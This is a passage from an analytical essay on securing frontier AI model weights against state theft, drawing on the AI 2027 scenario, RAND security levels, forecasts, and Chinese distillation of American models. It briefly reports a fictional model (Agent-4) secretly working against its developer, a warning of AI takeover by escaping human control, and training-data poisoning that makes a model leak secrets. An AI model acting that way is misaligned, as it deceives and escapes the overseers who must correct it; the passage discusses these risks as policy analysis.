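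One of the scenario's authors replied that a second theft was very plausible and that the choice had been a "toss up", decided by two considerations: OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder and slower, and China would gain less from one because it would be only two or three months behind during 2027, especially if the theft took months to prepare.

The time needed to copy the weights depends on the size of the file. Copying 10 terabytes in three months requires about 1.3 megabytes per second. At that rate, a thief who needs only a tenth of the file, as RAND advises developers to assume, would finish in about nine days. Dean expects the weights to shrink to five terabytes by December 2027, which would halve the copying time if OpenBrain left its limit on transfer speed unchanged.

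Another LessWrong user, who had commented on a draft of the scenario, later became less optimistic about the fix for similar reasons. Developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves might be able to compress a model further than the user had thought. The user guessed that China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 too.

OpenBrain could answer this with a tighter limit on its connections, which in the story are more than 60 times faster than RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes per month. But the limit wouldn't cover the fast links between training sites, so a thief might still be able to send the model out through them.

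The second consideration is weaker than it sounds, because a gap of a few months matters more when research is fast. By August 2027, OpenBrain's AI is making research 25 times faster, so two months of its progress equal about four years at the old pace. AI 2027 itself has some Chinese officials propose another theft that month, perhaps by physically getting into a data centre. The copying time does protect OpenBrain, because if models improve that quickly, a file that takes three months to copy may be obsolete when it arrives.

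### Whether a fast reaction is good enough

A sceptic could conclude from the scenario that developers can wait for a serious incident before hardening, rather than doing so years ahead. OpenBrain is at SL3 when Agent-2 is stolen, but it makes another theft much harder within about three months, loses no more weights, and keeps its lead.

The fix is so quick, however, that OpenBrain could have made it before the theft. OpenBrain used Agent-2 only internally, so no customers needed fast connections to it. At RAND's limit of about 19 kilobytes per second, the three-terabyte file would have taken five years to copy, or six months if the thieves had compressed it tenfold. This is a good argument for introducing a data cap now, but a much weaker one for new chips and shielded buildings.

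Waiting also shrinks OpenBrain's lead from six months to two. The theft isn't the only cause, because China's spy also passed on the design of Agent-3, but no response could have recovered Agent-2 once it was stolen. In September 2027 the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and asks to stop using it. The main argument against a pause is that DeepCent is just two months behind, and a joint committee of company and government officials hears the same argument in October. This is close to Aschenbrenner's fear that a small lead leaves no room for caution.

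The response also depends on someone noticing the theft. In the scenario, a monitor catches the transfer the same morning, whereas Dean's respondents gave the government a 47% chance of learning about a theft within a month. They put the chance of a crash programme reaching SL5 in six months at 33%, and multiplying the two figures gives about a 15% chance of both. OpenBrain's actual fix is much less demanding, so the chance of that kind of response should be higher.

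China's experience in the story supports early hardening more directly. China begins to isolate its development zone in 2026, before any major attack, and the American retaliation in 2027 mostly fails as a result. The isolation is still far from complete, since Dean expects American sabotage to slow DeepCent by 40% in December 2027.

The theft happens only 22 months after the scenario's publication. A two-year SL5 project that began on publication day would have finished in April 2027, too late to prevent the theft of Agent-2 and a month after Agent-3 appears, but before Agent-4 appears in September. A three-year project would have finished in 2028, after the story's AI had become superintelligent. Dean's 12-month estimate avoids this problem only because he assumes that the government and superhuman AI do much of the work.

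Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, questions an assumption that affects how much the theft matters. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the scenario wrongly assumes everyone else's defences will stay about the same while the leading AI's powers grow enormously. He is criticising the later part of the story, where AI threatens humanity. The objection applies less well to the security supplement, in which Dean has AI systems patching flaws on both sides and tentatively expects defenders to gain the advantage during 2028. If Buterin is right that defences would improve faster than the scenario assumes, reacting late becomes somewhat less risky.

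*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, discusses the critique that Chinese AI is always misaligned in the scenario and only American AI might be aligned, so safety and an American victory become the same goal. The post also includes the reply that the nationality of the first superintelligence matters less than whether it is aligned. In the scenario, the theft does most of its damage through the race, because a smaller lead makes OpenBrain unwilling to slow down. Someone who thinks the two countries could agree to slow down would expect the same theft to do less harm.

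On balance, the scenario supports taking the quick measures immediately. It is much weaker evidence for a long construction programme, which needs a separate case based on how late the dangerous models are likely to arrive.

### The scenario's dates and events so far

The AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo leads, regularly compares the scenario with reality. In February, its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. By August the group put the pace at 70 to 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the group had dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power.

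*AI 2027 Tracker* (April 2026), by an independent forecast-watcher in Hamburg, found more uneven results. It rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track. The author wrote that most capability predictions were running late while those about security and government were often early, although the scorecard marks only four predictions as behind. The clearest early case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found thousands of zero-days about a year before Agent-2 was supposed to have that skill.

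The main security predictions look like this in early December 2026:

| In the scenario | Scenario date | Events so far |
|---|---|---|
| The leading American company reaches SL3 | Mid-2026 | Anonymous insiders place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |
| China merges its AI companies and starts a secure development zone | Mid-2026 | No public sign by August 2026 |
| China is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About seven months behind by one measure |
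| AI is nearly as good as the best human hackers | Early 2027 | Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days by April 2026 |
| China steals a leading model's weights | February 2027 | No publicly confirmed theft |

In August the AI Futures Project doubted that either company deserved an SL3 rating, since neither was secure against its own AI agents, but thought the rating might be fairer for weights alone. An earlier copy of the same update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts China's gap at four months instead of seven and suggests that four may be too low.

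So AI's hacking skills have arrived earlier than in the scenario, while security is at best on schedule. China's national AI effort, which provides much of the motive and organisation for the theft in the scenario, seems to be behind schedule.

The AI 2027 team has changed its forecasts more than once. In April 2025 its members considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts, the dates they thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after, were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an AI that does all of a company's coding as well as its best engineer but faster and more cheaply, was 2030, whereas the scenario has one in March 2027. In July the team updated its timelines forecast and made the median a year and a half later.

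In January 2026 the press reported a delay in the AI 2027 forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the scenario's date of 2027 with new dates in the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. This overstated the change because it compared the authors' most likely year with their later medians. Kokotajlo wrote that their timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start and were now "a bit longer still".

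Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI's fast progress on long coding tasks had surprised them. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), which had argued in 2025 that the scenario's dates were too early, noted that the authors had drifted towards its view and then "snapped back". It also found many of the scenario's predictions surprisingly close to what had happened.

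The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It also clarified that the forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as technically feasible, without a government slowdown, so actual events may come later than forecast.

If events unfold at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, the equivalent of February 2027 falls between about May and December 2027. This estimate is crude because the scenario's events don't all depend on the same trend. The 18-month change in one forecaster's median within a few months is a bigger problem for a security planner, because nobody can redesign a three-year construction project every time the forecast changes.

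### The public record on stolen weights

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Anonymous lab insiders told Harris and Harris about regular thefts, but nobody has confirmed their accounts.

In a September advisory, American security agencies accused Chinese AI firms of distillation, according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘industrial-scale’ theft of AI technology* (2026). That headline and CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft of trade secrets* (2026) could be misread as reports of stolen weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation gets around the insider threat programmes and cybersecurity that American companies have bought to protect their weights.

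The absence of a confirmed case is some evidence that states do not already steal frontier weights at will. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, when the models will be more valuable. It would also be stronger evidence if victims usually reported this kind of theft, but a company may not notice that someone has copied a file, and a government that does find out may prefer to keep quiet while it investigates or retaliates. In the scenario, OpenBrain tells the White House about the theft, and AI 2027 mentions no public announcement.

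## How soon the protection will be needed

The need date is when a model exists whose theft by a state would do grave harm. People may disagree about this date because they have different models or harms in mind. Two people could agree about how fast AI is improving, yet one who worries about hacking might think the date has passed, while one who worries about military power might put it in the 2030s.

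### What counts as grave harm

The case for protecting a model depends on how much more harm a state could do with it than without it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in its ability to carry out tasks by itself. It also reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months. If he is right, stealing the best American model would give China a model that capable about six to nine months sooner. That head start would matter little if the model were only good at writing legal memos, but a lot if it could find flaws in a power grid's software before anyone had fixed them, or help design its own successor.

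A thief can copy a model as soon as its developer saves a usable version, which may be months before the public release. Outsiders who track only released models will therefore tend to notice the need for protection late.

No official threshold determines when a model needs SL5 protection. *Threat Model*, the part of the SL5 standard that describes attackers and targets, leaves each organisation to decide which abilities make that protection necessary.

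### AI that speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

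Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

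Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has. Her reading is reasonable, but it is a close call, because METR's main estimate of the speedup is slightly below two and the interval includes values above and below two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

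Cotra also works out what a doubling of overall progress implies for individual researchers:

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment computing). With the same computing power, labour must then become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive.
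3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close. But the second step depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for two thirds, that step would give only about three to five times.

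The formula also gives a rough estimate of what a thief would gain. Suppose a Chinese project has as many researchers as Anthropic but a tenth of the computing power for experiments. If neither used AI, the project's algorithms would improve at √0.1, or about a third, of Anthropic's pace. A stolen model that made its researchers ten times as productive would raise this to √(10 × 0.1) = 1, the same as Anthropic's pace before AI helped. The theft would triple the project's speed but still leave it well behind Anthropic, which would be using AI too. This probably overstates the gain, because running the stolen model would also use chips.

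In AI 2027, the model that China steals triples the pace of its developer's algorithmic progress. Cotra's range of two to three times suggests that Anthropic's best models in late 2026 may be close to that. Someone who found that theft alarming therefore has some reason to think that models already speed up AI research enough to need protection, or soon will.

### Hacking, biological weapons and military power

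Axios reported in June that leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

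Protection against the theft of models that are useful for hacking is therefore plausibly needed already. The main doubt is how much a leading state would gain from stealing one, since it already has skilled hackers. Axios notes that researchers can find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models. A stolen model is most dangerous before defenders have used an equally good one to repair their systems.

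On a cautious reading, the risk of biological weapons makes protection necessary even earlier. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would give people with basic technical training significant help in making such weapons. But that concern is mostly about individuals and small groups. A major state already employs biologists, so its theft of a model would do the most damage if it passed the model on or lost control of it.

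It is harder to predict when stolen AI would provide a military advantage. According to Axios, officials and lawmakers fear that China could use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. An intelligence agency could probably start using a stolen hacking model within weeks, but an army would have to fit AI into its equipment, training and chain of command.

| Model that a state might steal | Earliest plausible need date | Why the real date could be later |
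|---|---|---|
| Gives novices significant help with biological weapons | May 2025 | A major state already has the expertise |
| Breaks into company networks unaided | 2026 | Leading states already have skilled hackers |
| Doubles its developer's pace of progress | Late 2026 | The speed-up may be smaller, and the thief may lack chips |
| Could replace a company's human AI researchers | 2027 | Current models still do badly at open-ended research |
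| Gives a state's armed forces a large advantage | Unclear | Armed forces adopt new technology slowly |

The range is wide enough that "short timelines" and "long timelines" are poor labels for positions on security. Someone can expect AI researchers to keep their jobs until 2040 and still think the theft of a current hacking model would be a disaster.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

In August 2024, Kannegieter gave three main reasons to doubt that AGI would arrive by 2027. He argued that language models matched patterns instead of reasoning, that developers might run out of good training data, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. At the time, the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles where people averaged 84%. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would automate work like their own by 2060.

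Much of this is now out of date. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't reason. Surveys of AI researchers have also been inaccurate. In a December 2024 survey with more than 1,000 respondents, the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

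A newer argument for slow change accepts that models are improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect that people and organisations will limit AI's effects on society more than the models' own limitations do. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basis for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, AI spreads decades after it becomes possible.

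This is a good reason to expect a slow effect on hospitals or courts, and perhaps on armed forces. It matters much less for the other need dates. A state hacking unit doesn't need public trust or a new professional culture to use a stolen model, and an AI company is about as willing to adopt AI as any organization. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore give developers little reason to expect that a thief would be slow to benefit.

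They do have evidence about AI research in particular. They describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents try to write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This counts against the idea that a company could soon do without its human researchers. But it is compatible with METR's finding, since a model that can't write a good paper alone can still save researchers a great deal of time.

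Google DeepMind's experience also differs from Anthropic's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development, although AI had automated some parts. Decrypt's coverage adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

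A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements give very different impressions, but they aren't strictly contradictory. AI could do a large share of the work while the overall pace stays the same, for example if better models have become harder to develop. For the pace up to October, the report seems the better evidence because it assessed the question directly, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview about a successful product line.

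One leading developer appears to have sped up a lot, while another had not by October. The faster one matters more for security, because a state will presumably try to steal the best model it can find.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

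Some of the misses were large. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person three hours. It reached that level by April.

The same forecasters did much better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. This fits the view of Kapoor and his co-authors that AI's abilities can advance faster than its effects. The lack of large effects is therefore not much evidence that the protection won't be needed soon.

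Specialists have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that by December the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she reports that a new model reached roughly 12 hours within two months, and she calls her forecasts much too conservative. The 12-hour figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

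The forecasters behind AI 2027 changed their minds even faster. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated that, at the pace of progress it had measured, the scenario's final run from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Its forecasts barely moved in August. METR then published its assessment, and five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

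They estimate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate, an increase of 0.7, or roughly 80% of the 0.9 increase in METR's figure. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. Their simple extrapolations now mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

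Lifland and colleagues' revision does not independently confirm Cotra's view, because both rely heavily on one assessment of one company, with most of the key evidence redacted. Lifland and colleagues also say that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their revision is better evidence that well-informed people can go, in under three months, from thinking a development very unlikely to thinking it has happened. A shielded data centre takes far longer than that to build.

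Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He was talking about AI escaping human control, not about theft. But an AI would be worth stealing well before it could take over, so his warning implies that the protection will be needed before the end of 2029.

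### Whether slower progress justifies waiting

Expensive security can wait only if progress is slow compared with the time the defences take. People who expect slow progress often conclude that security can wait, but even a five-year lead may leave no time to spare. If the need date is five years away, at the end of 2031, the timing rule requires a developer to start a five-year project now and a four-year project within a year. A two-year project can wait until the end of 2029.

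Kannegieter's argument is a good test because he says that even a delay in AGI changes what governments should do. If AGI arrived in 2037 instead of 2027, a five-year security project could sensibly wait until 2032. But he was mainly objecting to desperate measures, such as nationalising labs or shutting out foreign researchers, and he wrote that slower progress was a reason to prepare better, not to stop caring. Starting the slowest security work early is fairly close to what he recommends.

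A simple model gives the risk of finishing late under different forecasts. It assumes that the need date hasn't arrived and that, until it does, it has the same chance of arriving each year. If the median wait is ten years, that chance is about 7%. With a median wait of M years, the chance that the date arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/M). The table applies this formula to a five-year project.

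| Median time to the need date | Too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in two years | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 99% | 2 points |
| 2 years | 82% | 91% | 9 points |
| 5 years | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| 10 years | 29% | 38% | 9 points |
| 20 years | 16% | 22% | 6 points |
| 40 years | 8% | 11% | 3 points |

Someone whose median estimate is that the protection will be needed in ten years loses as much by waiting as someone whose median is two. After a two-year wait, the risk of finishing late would stay at or below 10% only if the median were about 46 years or more, or about 26 if the project took only two years.

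Assuming a constant chance makes early dates more likely than some forecasters would accept. A forecaster with a median of only 12 years could still be nearly certain that nothing dangerous will happen in the next seven. So a developer whose project takes five years can safely wait two years if it is confident that no model worth protecting will exist before 2034. For a four-year project the date is 2033, and for a two-year project it is 2031.

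Little of the evidence supports that much confidence. Someone that confident would have to believe that the theft of today's hacking models would do no grave harm, that what METR found at Anthropic doesn't matter or won't continue, and that forecasters who mostly underestimated AI progress for 18 months are now overestimating it. Each of these could be true, and the first is quite defensible. But expecting AI to change society slowly isn't enough to establish the other two. Whether a smaller risk still justifies the cost of starting early is a separate question.

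Waiting adds the most risk for people whose median timeline is around four years. It adds little for people with the shortest timelines, as in the earlier invented example, because their project would probably be late anyway. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a site begun today could open four years too late. Lifland and his co-authors expect that China could then probably steal the training recipe and maybe the weights, and they mainly recommend pausing or slowing frontier development.

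But a secure site that opens as late as 2031 would still protect the models developers train after that. How much this is worth depends on what a thief has already taken. A stolen hacking model loses value as defenders fix the flaws it can find, so protecting its successors would still be useful. A stolen model that can do AI research could help the thief build its successors, so late protection would do much less good.

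## What hardening protects if capabilities leak in other ways

A rival can get a frontier model's abilities without stealing its weights. It can train its own model on a public model's answers, hire people who know the developer's methods, or discover those methods independently. If these routes gave China an equally good model within weeks, a developer could spend billions protecting its weights and gain almost nothing. But the weights are still worth guarding if these routes take many months or don't reproduce the most dangerous abilities.

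### How much Chinese companies copy

Most of the public evidence concerns distillation. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe how six Chinese companies got around American developers' restrictions. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and sent requests through proxy services called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. When a developer blocked one route, automated systems switched to another.

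*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's published figures. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four of the companies, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It links the largest campaign to Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. That averages 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might make.

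These figures only measure effort. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't estimate by how much. Some of their dates are also puzzling. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and the two American models came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek therefore couldn't have used them to train the original R1, though it may have used them for later versions.

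The AI researcher Nathan Lambert examined Anthropic's first accusations, made in February, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects). Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but doubted it was crucial.

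Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, which may be too dismissive. If they were as long as the others, they contained 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 into smaller models takes around 4 billion tokens.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. They were mainly investigating American firms that use Chinese models, and they drew on the agencies' advisory, so their conclusion isn't an independent measurement of distillation. The committees also heard classified briefings, which outsiders can't assess.

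Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

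Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, gives a technical reason to side with those two. He points out that developers mostly use another model's answers to get their own model started on reasoning. The larger gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason this way without any borrowed examples, though less efficiently. Beren therefore doesn't expect cutting off access to slow Chinese developers much. He works at Zyphra, which also distills other companies' models, so he has some stake in the question.

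### What distillation is worth in months

Epoch AI comes closest to estimating how much distillation helps. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation lets a company reach similar performance with less computing power. Epoch AI weakly guesses that it makes a tenfold gap "several times" smaller but doesn't close it. The evidence is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of how it was trained.

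We can roughly convert this guess into months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as useful each year. Effective computing power therefore grows about 15-fold a year, so a company with 1/g of the leader's effective computing power is about 12 × (log g / log 15) months behind.

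| Gain from distillation | Gap that remains | Time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 10 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 5 months |
| 5 times | 2 times | 3 months |

On these assumptions, distillation saves a rival about five to seven months and leaves it three to five months behind. The calculation is crude because it assumes that a model's ability depends only on effective computing power, and because the tenfold gap comes from comparing just a few companies. Published estimates of China's lag are somewhat longer. Sacks estimated six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates up to nine.

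The June reports that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agent tasks show that the gap can be small for one kind of work, but not how GLM's maker, Zhipu (also called Z.AI), closed it. The agencies say Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-year, which could have had a large or a small effect. Axios also quoted sceptics who doubted that good benchmark scores meant China had solved its chip shortage.

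Distillation also can't explain every change in the gap. SCSP puts China about 26 points behind on a broad index of capabilities in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. The gap grew during 2025 even though, according to the agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling American models at the time. SCSP cautions that convergence doesn't establish causation.

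### Models that outsiders can't query

Distilling a model requires using it, so a developer can prevent outsiders from distilling its best model by keeping it for internal research, at least while it keeps accounts and staff under control. This reply is important because the case for hardening is strongest for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

Once a model is public, hardening soon stops protecting its capabilities. In June, Axios reported that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5. By September, the agencies were reporting that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train its own model, Kimi K3.

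Keeping a model private may not preserve its lead for long, however. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. The House committees cite an American developer as saying that by September, Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's. Zhipu published the weights, so anyone could use the model. Nobody has explained publicly how Zhipu reached that level, but it apparently didn't need Mythos Preview's weights. This is probably the best evidence for the objection.

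Lebovic (2026) had seen signs of this in April. The White House had just written that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing an earlier GLM model's hacking skills as an example.

Five months can still be valuable if defenders use them. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A state that had stolen the weights in April could have looked for the same bugs before anyone fixed them.

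### What the weights add

A thief with the weights gets all of a model's abilities, while distillation copies some better than others. Epoch AI reports that a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on R1's output, scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions it scored only 49.1%, against 71.5% for R1. A version with 32 billion parameters reached 62.1% on the science questions, but it would cost more to train and run.

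Having the weights would also make distillation easier. Lambert notes that distillation in its original technical form requires the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, which developers don't fully expose to customers. Developers often hide the model's reasoning too. Someone with the weights could read both and generate as much training data as their chips allowed, and the developer couldn't stop them by closing an account.

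Stealing a model's weights saves a rival the time it would otherwise need to match the model after release, plus any time the developer keeps the model private. If distillation lets a rival match a model five months after its release, and the developer finishes the model three months before releasing it, stealing the finished weights would save the rival about eight months. A policy that stopped distillation would increase the time saved by theft and give the rival more reason to steal.

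### Why a few kilobytes are harder to guard

Know-how can leak even when the weights don't. Under RAND's SL5 limit on outgoing data, a thief would need years to copy the weights but could send out 10 kilobytes of notes in half a second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's framework for protecting algorithmic insights in July 2026. They list 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones involve:

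- former employees
- drawing secrets out of people in conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets.

RAND's experts considered human spying the most serious category of threat. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. RAND therefore relies on compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that each person sees only what they need. Its five security levels for insights match the five classes of attacker, and each builds on the measures RAND recommends for weights.

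| Insight security level | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection, private test versions of models |
| 2 | Informal need-to-know rules, encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, screening of new staff |
| 4 | Cryptographic barriers between compartments, soundproof rooms, strict travel rules |
| 5 | Nobody works across the most secret compartments, no remote work, on-site living quarters |

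AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which conflicts with the top levels. Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation common in secret American programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for the industry. RAND's experts largely agreed about the drawbacks and the need for strong security, but not about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, so the study is better evidence about how secrets leak than about how much the top levels would slow research.

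RAND's figures allow a rough comparison between losing methods and losing the weights, though RAND doesn't estimate the harm from losing a particular insight. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power and uses methods that are a year old. Because better algorithms triple the value of computing power each year, the rival has a thirtieth of the leader's effective computing power. Stealing the year's methods would raise this to a tenth, and the gain would carry over to the next models it trained. Stealing the weights would give it the leader's current model immediately, but it would still have a thirtieth of the leader's effective computing power for its next training run, unless the stolen model revealed the methods or helped with the research.

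So methods are most useful to a thief with plenty of chips and good engineers, while weights are most useful to one who can't carry out the training run. China has good engineers but is short of chips, which is a reason to protect weights first when defending against China. That reason would weaken if China obtained many more chips.

Hiring and independent discovery are even harder to stop. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But Epoch AI doubts that such copying can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, since it takes time to work out what worked and train a new model. Researchers also move in both directions, and the richest American companies can pay more. Early-career researchers at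 OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

### What a few months' lead is worth

A lead of a few months is worth more if AI speeds up research, as in the AI 2027 scenario. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up overall progress only tenfold, a five-month lead would equal about four years of progress at the old speed. With the doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic, the same lead would equal ten months.

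The leader may also pull further ahead. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms and models that then help build their successors. It says American models are at least several months ahead, and that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, and 12 to 24 months is more of a policy goal than a measured effect. But if the lead did grow that much, a single theft could erase most of it, so success against distillation would be a reason to spend more on protecting weights.

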